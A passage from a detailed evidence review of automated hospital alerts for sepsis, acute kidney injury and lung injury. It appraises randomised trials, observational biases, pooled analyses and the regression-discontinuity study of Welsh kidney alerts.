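Sending an alert to someone other than the treating doctor can filter out false alarms, but it adds a step that can fail. In the Michigan children's ICU, a bedside nurse had to complete a second screening form after each automated alert. If the nurse did not complete it properly, the software kept sending alerts.

Staff capacity can also limit the benefit of alerts. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) models a workflow in which a sepsis score prompts a physician assistant to check patients, who then start treatment within the same eight-hour shift. The assistant can check only a limited number of patients, and other clinicians may find some of them without the alert.

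A more sensitive alert can then do less good. In an invented example, the assistant can check ten patients in a shift. With a high threshold, the software flags ten patients, four of whom are septic, and the assistant finds all four. With a lower threshold, it flags 30, of whom six are septic. If the assistant checks ten of the 30 at random, they will find two on average. Ranking patients by risk would solve this, unless most of the highest scores belong to patients already on treatment.

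An American emergency department sped up antibiotics by alerting a pharmacist as well as the doctor, but MEnD-AKI, a larger trial of pharmacist-reviewed alerts for kidney injury, had disappointing results. It covered adults outside intensive care at eight hospitals. A deep learning model predicted moderate or severe kidney injury within 48 hours (Kane-Gill, 2026, *What MEnD-AKI Revealed About AI Alerts, With Sandra Kane-Gill, PharmD, MS*). A pharmacist reviewed each alert and sent the physician recommendations about the patient's drugs. The researchers randomised 38 hospital service groups to this system or a passive alert in the patient record.

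Major kidney events within 30 days (a composite that normally includes death, dialysis and lasting loss of kidney function) occurred in 50.8% of the pharmacist group and 42.9% of the passive-alert group. The groups differed in their existing illnesses, and after adjustment the odds ratio was 1.05 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.35). From a base of 42.9%, that interval runs from a benefit of about five percentage points to a harm of about seven, so a useful effect remains possible.

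Pharmacists could do nothing useful with 52.3% of the alerts. In some cases, doctors had recorded the patient's long-standing kidney disease in their notes but not in the coded history that the model used. Pharmacists were supposed to deliver the most urgent recommendations by phone, but they did so in only 12% of cases and otherwise sent emails. The trial therefore provides little evidence about what a prompt call from a pharmacist could achieve.

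A hospital can also have alerts call for help automatically, so that clinicians don't have to decide whether to call. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues of an alert that summoned the rapid response team in this way. After the hospital introduced it, fewer inpatients died and the team responded to more calls, but the comparison was not randomised. Automatic calls could also overwhelm a team if the score that triggers them is often wrong.

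### Better models and better targets

Developers can reasonably reply that many trials tested crude alerts, and that better timing, fewer false alarms and a planned response could produce different results. Their models have improved. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, Epic's redesigned model had a positive predictive value of 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the original at the same sensitivity. Kane-Gill and Dutta's team both suggest that using the text of clinical notes could improve predictions further.

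But these improvements mainly concern whether an alert is correct. MEnD-AKI used a model with an AUROC of 0.82 and a human reviewer, but it still did not reach doctors as intended. As Kane-Gill put it, good discrimination "doesn't necessarily translate into a good alert". By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the redesigned Epic model, but Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure the model's effect on patients.

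A more radical idea is to alert staff only about patients the alert is likely to help. Patients at the highest risk may not benefit, because staff may already be watching them closely or they may be too ill for an alert to make a difference. This method, called *uplift modelling*, uses data from an earlier randomised trial to estimate each patient's risk with and without an alert. The predicted benefit is the difference between the two.

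The reanalysis of the Pennsylvania kidney trial used this method. With an alert, the change in creatinine was about 5% lower among patients with high predicted benefit and about 5% higher among those with low predicted benefit. A model that predicted only how ill patients would become did not distinguish those who benefited. The result is promising but needs testing on new patients, because this method can easily pick up chance patterns in a single trial.

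Yale University's *Learning Alerts for Acute Kidney Injury* describes a trial of 2,046 patients at four teaching hospitals, divided into two groups. In the "recommended" group, doctors received alerts only about patients whose estimated probability of benefit was above 50%. In the "anti-recommended" group, they received alerts only about the others. The primary outcome was progression of kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days. The registry lists the trial as completed but gives no results.

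If the recommended group does better than the other group, it could be because alerts help patients with high scores or because they harm the rest. Suppose half of the patients have high scores. If alerts prevent four bad outcomes per 100 high-scoring patients and do nothing for the others, the recommended group will do two percentage points better. It will also do two points better if alerts do nothing for high-scoring patients and cause four bad outcomes per 100 among the others, in which case the hospital should switch the alerts off. The researchers can tell which is happening by comparing patients with and without an alert at each level of predicted benefit, because the trial also randomised who got an alert.

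The trial may be too small to detect whether targeting the alerts makes a difference. If about 21% of patients have the primary outcome, as in ELAIA-1, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about five percentage points between the two main groups, and less power for comparisons within them. Targeting would need to have a very large effect to be detected, which seems unlikely given how little the alert's effect varied between types of patient in ELAIA-1.

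## Whether earlier treatment improves outcomes

An alert that gets a patient treated sooner helps only if earlier treatment works better. The evidence that it does is strongest in lung injury, where smaller ventilator breaths reduced deaths in a large randomised trial. In sepsis, earlier antibiotics probably help patients in shock, but the benefit for other patients seems small. In kidney injury, none of the trials has shown that earlier care prevents deaths or dialysis, although one from 2025 suggests that it can prevent moderate injury after surgery.

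### Antibiotic delay in observational studies

The usual argument for sepsis alerts relies on observational studies, which compare patients whom doctors happened to treat early or late. *Duration of hypotension before initiation of effective antimicrobial therapy* (Kumar et al., 2006) covered 2,731 patients with septic shock, a condition in which blood pressure stays dangerously low. Survival was 79.9% among patients who received an effective antimicrobial drug within an hour of the fall in blood pressure. Over the next six hours, it was an average of 7.6 percentage points lower for each further hour of delay.

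Timing alone can't explain these results. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Delayed antimicrobial therapy linked with higher mortality in septic shock*, 558 patients had received antimicrobials before their blood pressure fell, and 52.2% of them died, compared with about 20% of those who received an effective drug in the first hour afterwards. One likely reason is that the study included only patients who went into shock, so it left out everyone whose early antibiotics had prevented it. The researchers measured the delay until patients received an effective drug, so a patient with a resistant infection could get an antibiotic quickly and still count as treated late, and an alert would not prevent that kind of delay.

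Seymour, Gesten and colleagues (2017), in *Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis*, found a much weaker association in 49,331 emergency patients at 149 hospitals in New York State. The odds of death were 4% higher for each hour that passed before antibiotics were given (odds ratio 1.04, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.06). At the average mortality of 22.8%, this is an increase of about 0.7 percentage points per hour, roughly a tenth of the 2006 figure. The association seemed stronger in patients on vasopressors.

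Each additional hour before staff took a blood culture was also associated with 4% higher odds of death, although a culture doesn't treat anything. Staff usually take cultures just before they give antibiotics, so the time to a culture may reflect the time to treatment. But the same association would also be expected if prompt care were a sign of a better-run department or a patient who was easier to diagnose.

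Seymour and colleagues calculated that a hidden factor could explain their main result only if it were at least twice as common in patients who completed the bundle an hour later and raised the odds of death by more than 35%. A single factor like that seems unlikely, but several weaker ones together could have a similar effect.

### Confounding by severity

Doctors treat the sickest patients first, which can make early treatment look harmful. In 24 Norwegian emergency departments, 13.6% of patients who received antibiotics within an hour died within 30 days, compared with 5.9% of those treated after two to three hours, according to *Early diagnosis of sepsis in emergency departments, time to treatment*. This problem is called confounding by severity, because how ill patients are affects both how soon they are treated and whether they survive.

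The bias can also exaggerate the benefit of speed. A frail patient with confusion and no fever may wait longer for a diagnosis and also be more likely to die, whatever the treatment. Researchers adjust for the differences they have recorded, which can change the result substantially. *Optimal timing of antibiotics administration for sepsis or septic shock* covers 15,317 emergency patients. Of those treated within an hour, 35.9% died, compared with 47.4% of the others. After adjustment, the early group's hazard of death was only 6% lower (hazard ratio 0.94, 0.89 to 0.98). Since recorded differences appear to explain most of the gap, unrecorded ones could plausibly explain the rest.

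Patients must also survive long enough to receive late treatment. Someone who dies after two hours can't be in the group that received antibiotics after five, so the late group looks healthier than it should, which is called "immortal-time" bias. In *Timing of Antibiotics in ICU Pneumonia*, patients who received antibiotics earlier died more often, but the paper lists immortal-time bias and the lack of adjustment for severity among its limitations.

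### Antibiotics in the ambulance

The PHANTASi trial avoided most of these problems by randomising patients. Alam, Oskam and colleagues (2017), in *Prehospital antibiotics in the ambulance for sepsis*, trained Dutch ambulance crews to recognise sepsis and had them give an intravenous antibiotic to half of the patients with suspected sepsis. The other half got antibiotics only after reaching hospital. Patients in the ambulance group received antibiotics about 96 minutes sooner.

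Within 28 days, 120 of 1,535 patients in the ambulance group (7.8%) died, compared with 93 of 1,136 under usual care (8.2%), a relative risk of 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.24). Alam and colleagues concluded that antibiotics in the ambulance did not improve survival, however ill the patients were.

This result is compatible with the New York study. If the odds of death rise by 4% an hour, treatment 96 minutes sooner would lower mortality from 8.2% to about 7.7%, close to the trial's estimate of 7.8%. A trial would need more than 50,000 patients per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting such a small difference. The researchers designed this trial to detect a fall of six percentage points because they expected mortality of about 40%. The confidence interval excludes a fall of more than 2.5 points, so large benefits like those in the 2006 study do not apply to most patients with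 suspected sepsis.

Only 103 patients in the trial had shock, too few to show whether early antibiotics changed their risk of death. Of the 66 who received early antibiotics, 19 died (29%), compared with 10 of the 37 who did not (27%). The relative risk was 1.07, with a confidence interval from 0.56 to 2.04, so early treatment could have nearly halved the risk of death or doubled it.

Some crews also broke the randomisation by opening envelopes until they found one that assigned the patient to antibiotics. Alam and colleagues report that the groups were similar, but among patients with a recorded qSOFA score, 22% of the ambulance group had at least two danger signs, compared with 17% of the usual-care group (p ≈ 0.003 by a simple test). Patients with at least two signs died about twice as often as the others, so the imbalance could have hidden a reduction in mortality of about 0.3 percentage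 points.

Other randomised evidence is just as imprecise. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 872 emergency patients in which a one-hour treatment protocol brought antibiotics forward by 73 minutes. The adjusted risk ratio for death was 0.81, with an interval of 0.48 to 1.39. The paper also notes that, among trials of antibiotics given before arrival at hospital, deaths fell most in those with the highest control-group mortality.

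### Why delay may matter more in shock

A patient in shock has little time to spare because low blood pressure is already depriving the organs of oxygen. In a milder infection, the body may cope for several hours.

The same relative effect also saves more lives when the risk of death is high. With an odds ratio of 1.04 per hour, treating patients an hour earlier lowers mortality by about 0.3 percentage points if 8% would otherwise die, and by about 0.9 points if 40% would.

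The benefit of early antibiotics also depends on the diagnosis. Prescott and colleagues estimate that 10–30% of patients who start treatment for sepsis turn out not to have a bacterial infection, so antibiotics can't help them however early they are given. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* also analysed patients without early shock separately. Among them, timing made no difference to those with possible sepsis, but those with probable sepsis did best if they received antibiotics within an hour.

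This is a problem for alerts in intensive care because staff already watch patients in shock most closely. To help, an alert would have to identify these patients before the shock began, or identify a new infection in someone who was in shock for another reason.

### Current advice on timing and screening

The 2026 guideline keeps the 2021 advice on when to give antibiotics in hospital.

| Patient | Advice on antibiotics |
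|---|---|
| Possible, probable or definite septic shock | Give immediately, ideally within an hour of recognition |
| Probable or definite sepsis without shock | Give immediately, ideally within an hour of recognition |
| Possible sepsis without shock | Investigate quickly, and give within three hours if concern about infection remains |
| Infection unlikely and no shock | Wait and monitor closely |

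The one-hour recommendations are strong, but Prescott and colleagues rate the evidence for all four as very low certainty. They justify the strong wording by the high risk of death in septic shock and the more consistent evidence there. This is a reasonable judgement under uncertainty, but it doesn't prove that an alert that speeds treatment by an hour will save lives. The three-hour limit gives doctors time to investigate possible sepsis, a category that probably includes many patients with a false or early alert.

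The guideline strongly recommends hospital programmes that include sepsis screening for high-risk patients. It favours SIRS or one of several early warning scores over qSOFA as a single screening tool, mainly because qSOFA misses too many cases. Early warning scores add up points for abnormal vital signs. In a study of 221,429 ambulance records, qSOFA detected only 23% of patients with sepsis, while an early warning score called NEWS2 detected 73%. But only 6.5% of the positive NEWS2 results were correct, so a hospital that switched from qSOFA to NEWS2 would miss fewer cases but could have many more false alerts.

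Prescott and colleagues acknowledge that SCREEN, the Saudi ward trial, used qSOFA and reported fewer deaths. They suggest that the score can detect general deterioration even though it is poor at detecting sepsis. The guideline does not recommend any machine-learning tool for screening and calls for studies that compare them. It does suggest that a team gather at the bedside after a positive screen to speed up diagnosis and treatment, which involves much more than sending an alert.

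### Protecting the kidneys before creatinine rises

No drug reverses established acute kidney injury. Dialysis replaces some kidney function but does not repair the kidneys, and the rest of treatment is mostly managing fluids, blood pressure and drugs. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Biomarker-guided Intervention to Prevent Acute Kidney Injury* describes the benefit of these supportive measures as presumed. This may help explain why the alerts in ELAIA-1 and ELAIA-2 did not clearly improve outcomes.

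Surgery offers a better opportunity because doctors know when kidney injury is likely to occur. They can measure two urine proteins, TIMP-2 and IGFBP7, that rise hours before creatinine does when kidney cells are under stress. The PrevAKI trials used a test for these proteins to select patients for protective care after heart surgery. *Prevention of cardiac surgery associated acute kidney injury* cites single-centre trials in which the KDIGO guideline's measures significantly reduced kidney injury. It reports a multicentre trial that tested whether more hospitals could deliver these measures, in preparation for a larger trial.

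The larger trial was BigpAK-2, which Zarbock, Ostermann and colleagues (2025) describe in *A preventive care strategy to reduce moderate or severe acute kidney injury*. It enrolled 1,180 patients in 34 European hospitals. All had had major surgery, were in intensive or high-dependency care, and had a positive urine test and at least one other risk factor. Half received usual care. For the others, staff followed a protocol for at least 12 hours:

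- check every three hours whether more fluid would help the heart pump more blood, and give it only if so
- keep mean arterial pressure above 65 mm Hg, with drugs if necessary
- stop drugs that can harm the kidneys, and withhold RAAS inhibitors for at least 48 hours
- control blood sugar

The table uses figures from *BigPAK-2*, The Bottom Line's appraisal of the trial. The rates for each stage are calculated from the appraisal's breakdown of patients with kidney injury.

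| Outcome | Protective care | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Any kidney injury within 72 hours | 36.5% | 40.8% |
| Stage 1 | 22% | 19% |
| Stage 2 | 9% | 16% |
| Stage 3 | 6% | 6% |
| Dialysis within 90 days | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| Death within 90 days | 7.0% | 7.0% |

The primary outcome, stage 2 or 3 injury, fell from 22.3% to 14.4% (odds ratio 0.57, 95% confidence interval 0.40 to 0.79), or about one fewer case for every 13 patients. Almost all of the reduction was in stage 2 injury, and some of the patients who avoided it probably had stage 1 injury instead.

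Kidney specialists writing for NephJC (2025) doubt that the protocol prevented kidney damage. The two measures most strongly linked to the better result were avoiding low blood pressure and stopping RAAS inhibitors. Both can lower creatinine by raising the pressure that drives filtration, even if the kidney tissue is no healthier. The urine markers, which should reflect stress on the kidney itself, fell by about the same amount in both groups.

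This objection is serious but not conclusive. Low blood pressure can injure the kidneys, so preventing it could protect tissue as well as lower creatinine. The trial was also too small to rule out a survival benefit, because the confidence interval for the difference in deaths extends about three percentage points in either direction. If one in ten of the prevented stage 2 or 3 injuries would have led to a death, mortality would have fallen by only 0.8 percentage points, and a trial would need about 15,000 patients per arm to detect that.

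BigpAK-2 is the best evidence that acting before creatinine rises can reduce kidney injury, but it provides limited evidence about electronic alerts. Staff had a specific protocol and checked patients repeatedly, yet fewer than half of the protective-care group received every measure. Software could identify patients who need the urine test, but an alert alone would not provide the care that followed the test in the trial. The diagnostics company bioMérieux funded the trial.

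### Smaller breaths for injured lungs

Low tidal volume ventilation is the clearest case of a treatment that saves lives when staff use it. The ARDS Network, a group of American hospitals, tested it in a trial published in 2000. According to an appraisal by Washington University, the researchers randomised 861 patients with acute lung injury or ARDS to breaths that started at 12 ml per kg of predicted body weight or to breaths of about 6 ml per kg.

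Of the patients given smaller breaths, 31.0% died before they could go home and breathe unaided, compared with 39.8% of those given larger ones. The difference of 8.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 15.3) means one fewer death for every 11 patients given smaller breaths. These patients also spent more days off the ventilator.

The true benefit may be somewhat smaller. The researchers stopped the trial early because the results were good, which tends to exaggerate an effect. Washington University also points out that 12 ml per kg was more than doctors typically used. Before the trial, patients were getting breaths of about 670 ml, or roughly 10 ml per kg for a man of 170 cm, so the trial may have given many control patients larger breaths than before.

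Doctors have much better grounds for using small ventilator breaths than for giving antibiotics quickly. *An Update on Management of Adult Patients with Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* (Qadir, Sahetya and colleagues, 2024) keeps a strong recommendation for breaths of 4 to 8 ml per kg. For patients with both sepsis and ARDS, SCCM's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) recommends 6 ml per kg rather than more than 10, based on high-certainty evidence. It also notes that doctors often miss ARDS or diagnose it late.

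But an alert can't repeat the benefit of the 2000 trial if usual care has already moved most of the way to the target. The trial compared breaths that differed by about 6 ml per kg, and an alert today would usually change them by much less. If the benefit were proportional to the reduction, each ml per kg would lower mortality by about 1.5 percentage points:

| Change in tidal volume | Example | Fall in mortality |
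|---|---|---|
| 12 to 6 ml per kg | The ARDS Network trial | 8.8 points |
| 9.2 to 6 ml per kg | Mayo Clinic patients with unrecorded lung injury, if fully corrected | 4.7 points |
| 8.0 to 7.2 ml per kg | The change in the Michigan operating-room trial | 1.2 points |
| 7.1 to 6 ml per kg | The average at 49 hospitals before a later trial, if fully corrected | 1.6 points |

These figures are rough, and they are probably optimistic because the largest breaths may do most of the harm. In that case, going from 8 to 7 ml per kg would help less than going from 12 to 11. If 35% of patients would otherwise die, a trial would need about 25,000 patients with ARDS per arm to detect a fall in mortality of 1.2 percentage points. The INPUT trial of ordering prompts faced the same difficulty, because small breaths were already common in its ICUs.

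### How much an alert could gain

The possible benefit of a successful alert differs greatly between the three conditions. The table covers the case where every patient has the condition and staff make the change for all of them.

| Condition | Change in care | Deaths prevented per 1,000 patients | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | Antibiotics one hour sooner | About 7 | Observational study, which may overstate or understate the effect |
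| Kidney injury after surgery | Protective care before creatinine rises | None shown, but about 80 fewer stage 2 or 3 injuries | Randomised trial |
| Lung injury, very large breaths | 12 to 6 ml per kg | 88 | Randomised trial |
| Lung injury, typical breaths today | 8.0 to 7.2 ml per kg | About 12 | Extrapolation from the same trial |

A real alert would achieve less, because it would change care for only some patients. If the Vanderbilt sepsis alert had brought treatment forward by an hour for all 61 septic patients who were not yet on antibiotics, it would have prevented about one death for every 1,000 patients who triggered it. A lung injury alert that was correct half the time and reduced the size of each breath by 0.8 ml per kg might prevent about six deaths per 1,000.

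Hospitals could probably gain more by sending ventilator alerts only about the largest breaths. On the same assumption, reducing breaths from 500 ml to 6 ml per kg would lower the risk of death by about five percentage points for a 160 cm woman with ARDS. The software would also not interrupt staff about patients already close to the target.

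## Why non-randomised studies and pooled analyses report larger benefits

Most studies of electronic alerts have not randomised patients. Many compare a hospital's patients before and after it installed the software, and they often show markedly fewer deaths afterwards. A pooled analysis combines several studies into one estimate, so including these studies alongside randomised trials raises the estimated benefit. For kidney injury alerts, the difference between randomised and non-randomised results is too large to be explained by chance. For sepsis alerts, the randomised trials are too imprecise to rule out the larger benefit found in non-randomised studies.

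### How sepsis studies add up to 29% fewer deaths

*Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care*, published by Zhang and colleagues in 2022, reports the most favourable pooled result for sepsis alerts. It combined six randomised and 30 non-randomised studies and estimated that the relative risk of death with an alert was 0.71 (95% credible interval 0.62 to 0.81), or 29% fewer deaths. A credible interval is the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval. The relative risk was 0.85 (0.61 to 1.17) in the randomised trials alone and 0.69 (0.59 to 0.80) in the non-randomised studies alone.

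The combined figure is so close to the non-randomised one because of the method. A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, an estimate of the effect before the new data arrive, and then updates it. Zhang and colleagues used the non-randomised result as the prior and the trials as the new data. The more precise an estimate is, the more it counts. On the logarithmic scale that statisticians use for ratios, the standard error is about 0.166 for the trials and 0.078 for the other studies. Each weight is one divided by the square of the standard error, which gives about 36 for the trials and 165 for the rest:

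pooled ratio = exp[(36 × ln 0.85 + 165 × ln 0.69) ÷ (36 + 165)] = 0.72

This simple version almost reproduces the published result, and the non-randomised studies account for 82% of the weight. The table shows how the result changes if a reader gives those studies less weight.

| Weight given to the non-randomised studies | Pooled relative risk | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.72 | 0.62–0.82 |
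| A quarter | 0.76 | 0.61–0.95 |
| A tenth | 0.80 | 0.61–1.04 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.61–1.17 |

Nobody knows how much to discount the non-randomised studies, but giving them full weight is hard to justify. Zhang and colleagues argue that the trials are few, small and possibly unrepresentative, and that the non-randomised studies show what happens in ordinary practice, which is a good reason to look at both. In this analysis, the Bayesian method carries most of the bias in the non-randomised studies into the pooled result, although Zhang and colleagues write that it partly overcomes that bias.

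They found little sign that researchers had published only favourable results. Most of the significant p-values were very small, whereas selective reporting tends to produce many just below 0.05. This suggests that many of the differences in mortality were real. It doesn't show that the alerts caused them, because a fall in mortality with any other cause would produce the same pattern.

The randomised part of the analysis has problems too. In the second Vanderbilt trial, one of the six, both groups had alerts. Another trial tested a wearable patch that continuously monitored surgical patients, which is a much broader change than an alert.

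In intensive care the relative risk was 0.90 (0.73 to 1.11), compared with 0.71 on wards and 0.68 in emergency departments. Zhang and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the close monitoring that ICU patients already receive, but the mix of study designs could explain part of the difference. Three of the seven intensive care studies they listed were randomised, compared with three of the other 29. The difference between ICUs and wards could also be due to chance (p ≈ 0.07 by a simple test on the published figures).

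The evidence that machine learning works better than fixed rules is even weaker. The relative risk was 0.56 with machine learning and 0.73 with fixed rules, but only four studies tested machine learning, and only one of them, the San Francisco trial of 142 patients, was randomised.

*The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* (Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck, 2025) pooled only randomised trials. Across seven trials with 3,409 septic patients, the odds ratio for death was 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.18). Patients in the alert groups received antibiotics about five minutes sooner (confidence interval 26 minutes sooner to 17 minutes later). Ein Alshaeba and colleagues conclude that the evidence is insufficient to recommend screening for sepsis and that guideline writers should reconsider their advice. The result is also compatible with a large reduction in deaths,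 so it doesn't show that screening fails.

Their search ended in June 2024, before SCREEN, the Saudi ward trial, was published. Adding SCREEN's adjusted relative risk of 0.85 would barely change the pooled estimate but would make it clearly statistically significant, because SCREEN would carry more than 90% of the weight. The new pooled estimate would therefore mostly reflect SCREEN's result and be open to the same doubts about the pandemic.

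### What else changes when a hospital installs an alert

The benefit measured in a before-and-after study includes any improvement between the two periods, whether or not the alert caused it. Hospitals that install a sepsis alert usually also train staff, write a treatment protocol and check how well people follow it.

In *An electronic warning system helps reduce the time to diagnosis of sepsis*, Westphal, Pereira and colleagues (2018) followed 637 patients from the wards and emergency room of a private hospital in southern Brazil over ten years. Because the hospital went through several stages, its records show how misleading a simple comparison could be. The table gives selected years.

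| Year | How staff found sepsis | Patients | In shock | Died in hospital | Died within 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | No surveillance | 34 | 68% | 50% | 15% |
| 2007 | Manual checks by nursing staff | 59 | 61% | 32% | 17% |
| 2010 | Electronic alert to a telephone operator | 95 | 57% | 38% | 17% |
| 2011 | Electronic alert to the nurse's phone | 101 | 65% | 29% | 14% |
| 2015 | The same, with compulsory charting | 91 | 41% | 24% | 19% |

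Hospital mortality halved between 2006 and 2015, but the largest single fall came with manual checks, before the hospital had an electronic alert. Mortality was higher in the first year with the alert than in the last year without it. Comparing only 2006 with 2015 would therefore credit the alert with a fall that began before it was introduced. With so few patients, chance could explain much of these changes.

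Mortality at 28 days did not fall. In 2006, 12 of the 17 hospital deaths came after day 28, compared with 5 of 22 in 2015. If giving antibiotics a few hours sooner were saving lives, most of the reduction in deaths should appear in the first weeks.

Westphal and colleagues conclude more cautiously that electronic systems shorten the time to diagnosis and antibiotics. Even this is uncertain, because they measured the time to diagnosis from the moment the warning system identified the patient. Manual checks and the electronic score used different criteria, so the starting point differed between the two methods. A warning that comes later in the illness can shorten the measured delay even if no patient is diagnosed sooner.

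Studies of manual alerts also suggest that software may not account for all of the benefit. Kim, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, pooled 22 studies, only one of them randomised. The relative risk of death was 0.78 (0.67 to 0.92) with electronic alerts and 0.86 (0.68 to 1.07) with manual ones, such as an announcement in the department. This difference could easily be due to chance. Training and extra attention to sepsis probably accompanied both kinds of alert and may explain much of the benefit.

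The distinction between automated and non-electronic alerts is also unclear. Kim and colleagues classified three studies as non-electronic that Zhang and colleagues counted as automated. Kim and colleagues also rated 16 of their 22 studies at low overall risk of bias, which seems generous because all but one were observational.

Mortality can also appear to improve because hospitals tend to act after a bad year. A hospital that treats 200 septic patients a year and has a long-run mortality of 20% will usually record a yearly rate between 14% and 26% by chance alone. If it installs an alert after a year at 25%, the best forecast for the next year is 20% even if the alert does nothing. A before-and-after study would then find a relative risk of 0.80.

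Training and protocols can reasonably be counted as part of the intervention, since a hospital wants to know whether the whole programme works, but the programme still needs a fair comparison. Selby and colleagues tested such a programme for kidney injury in a stepped-wedge trial and found that care improved substantially but deaths did not fall.

### How more diagnoses can lower the death rate

Without silent alerts to identify comparable patients, extra diagnoses of mild sepsis can make mortality seem to fall.

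A hypothetical hospital has 1,000 infected patients a year. Before the alert is introduced, doctors diagnose sepsis in the 100 sickest, of whom 25 die. With the alert, they diagnose the same 100 and another 50 with milder illness, four of whom die. Mortality among patients diagnosed with sepsis falls from 25% to 19%, even though every patient has the same outcome in both years.

| Patients | Before the alert | With the alert |
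|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed with sepsis | 25 of 100 died (25.0%) | 29 of 150 died (19.3%) |
| Infected, no sepsis diagnosis | 18 of 900 died (2.0%) | 14 of 850 died (1.6%) |
| All infected patients | 43 of 1,000 died (4.3%) | 43 of 1,000 died (4.3%) |

Mortality among patients with a sepsis diagnosis falls by 23% (relative risk 0.77), although the alert prevented no deaths. Mortality also falls among patients without the diagnosis, because the 50 reclassified patients were healthier than those already diagnosed and sicker than those who remained undiagnosed. A researcher who used the undiagnosed patients as a check would therefore not detect the problem.

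The Brazilian figures fit this pattern. Between 2006 and 2015, the number of septic patients in shock rose from 23 to 37, while the number without shock rose from 11 to 54. Most of the additional patients had sepsis without shock, which is less deadly, though the hospital may also have become busier.

At least four of the studies that Kim and colleagues pooled used diagnosis codes to find septic patients, so this error could affect their results. Researchers can also avoid it by counting deaths among all admitted patients, as in SCREEN.

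### Prompt and slow responses to TREWS

The 2022 evaluation of TREWS, the Johns Hopkins sepsis warning, by Adams and colleagues compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with those whose alert nobody confirmed in that time. The software monitored 590,736 patients in five hospitals. According to Taj and colleagues, the main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the software had identified before they started antibiotics.

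*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, reports that, after adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower with prompt confirmation (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7% (9.4% to 27.0%). These figures imply that about 14% of patients died after a prompt confirmation and about 18% died without one.

Every patient in this comparison had an alert, so the result concerns how quickly clinicians responded. It can't show how many patients would have died if the hospitals had not installed TREWS.

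The comparison also does not establish that responding quickly saved lives, because it is open to the same biases as studies of antibiotic timing. For example, if a patient dies within the first hour, the alert may count as unconfirmed because nobody had time to respond.

Adams and colleagues adjusted for how patients presented and how ill they were. They also excluded patients already on antibiotics, which removed many alerts that came too late to be useful. In Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*, Roy Adams said that a broad team of experts had tried to control for as many factors as possible. The researchers call the result an association and do not claim cause and effect. For example, Freethink notes that an overstretched team might leave an alert pending for hours and also give worse care in other ways.

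The remaining bias would have to be fairly strong to explain the whole result. Suppose that doctors are slower to confirm alerts for patients with vague symptoms, that 24% of these patients die compared with 12% of those with typical symptoms, and that prompt confirmation has no effect on deaths. The full gap would appear if, after allowing for everything the researchers measured, vague symptoms were present in 19% of patients whose alerts were confirmed promptly and 47% of the others. An imbalance that large seems possible but unlikely, although several smaller ones could add up to the same effect.

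The TREWS result therefore justifies a randomised trial, but it is a poor estimate of what that trial would find. Taj and colleagues reviewed four studies of AI for sepsis, including the TREWS study. All four showed faster or more complete care, but only the two non-randomised studies reported lower mortality.

### Patients just above and below a threshold

Researchers can sometimes get close to a randomised comparison without running a trial, as Xie, Geldsetzer and colleagues did for the alerts that Wales introduced across its health service (*Effects of nationwide alerting for acute kidney injury*, 2025).

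Most of these alerts appear when creatinine reaches 1.5 times the patient's baseline. A patient with a 51% rise gets an alert but is otherwise nearly identical to one with a 49% rise, because small measurement errors can put a patient on either side of the threshold. *Regression discontinuity* compares outcomes just below and just above the threshold. If alerts change outcomes, they should change abruptly at that point.

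The threshold did not determine perfectly who got an alert, because some patients below it met the other KDIGO rule, a rise of 26 µmol/l within 48 hours. The researchers allowed for this with a simple correction:

effect of an alert = jump in the outcome ÷ jump in the chance of an alert

For example, if crossing the threshold raises the chance of an alert by 60 percentage points and lowers mortality by 0.6 points, the alert lowers mortality by one point among patients whose alert depended on the threshold.

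The study covered 861,494 emergency hospital presentations between 2016 and 2021, of which 5.8% triggered an alert. Xie and colleagues used the first creatinine test of each admission and gave the most weight to patients closest to the threshold.

| Outcome in hospital patients | Just below the threshold | Effect of an alert, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Death within a year | 29.8% | +1.3 (−3.1 to 4.7) |
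| Emergency readmission or emergency department visit within 180 days | 53.0% | +0.1 (−3.8 to 4.2) |
| Kidney injury coded in the hospital record | 16.1% | +5.9 (2.2 to 7.6) |

The alerts had no detectable effect on peak creatinine, later kidney function or stays of more than a week. Seven of the eight Welsh health boards showed the alert as text under the creatinine result. In the eighth, the laboratory also telephoned the clinical team, who had to complete a care bundle. The calls led to more coding and more repeat creatinine tests, but not to better kidney outcomes. In a separate analysis of patients recently discharged from hospital, the alerts did not reduce deaths either.

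Several checks support the method. Patients on either side of the threshold were similar in age, kidney function and deprivation. Outcomes that an alert should not affect, such as new cancer diagnoses, did not jump at the threshold, nor did outcomes in data from before Wales introduced the alerts.

The design also avoids the main weakness of before-and-after studies. Patients just above and just below the threshold were treated in the same years by the same doctors with the same training, so a general improvement in care would affect both groups equally.

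But the result applies only to patients near the threshold, who mostly had mild injury. An alert might do more for someone whose creatinine has tripled. Some patients just below the threshold probably triggered an alert a day or two later, which would shrink any difference. The study also provides little evidence about intensive care, since it began with the first blood test of an emergency admission and the laboratory did not telephone ICUs.

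### Before-and-after studies of kidney alerts

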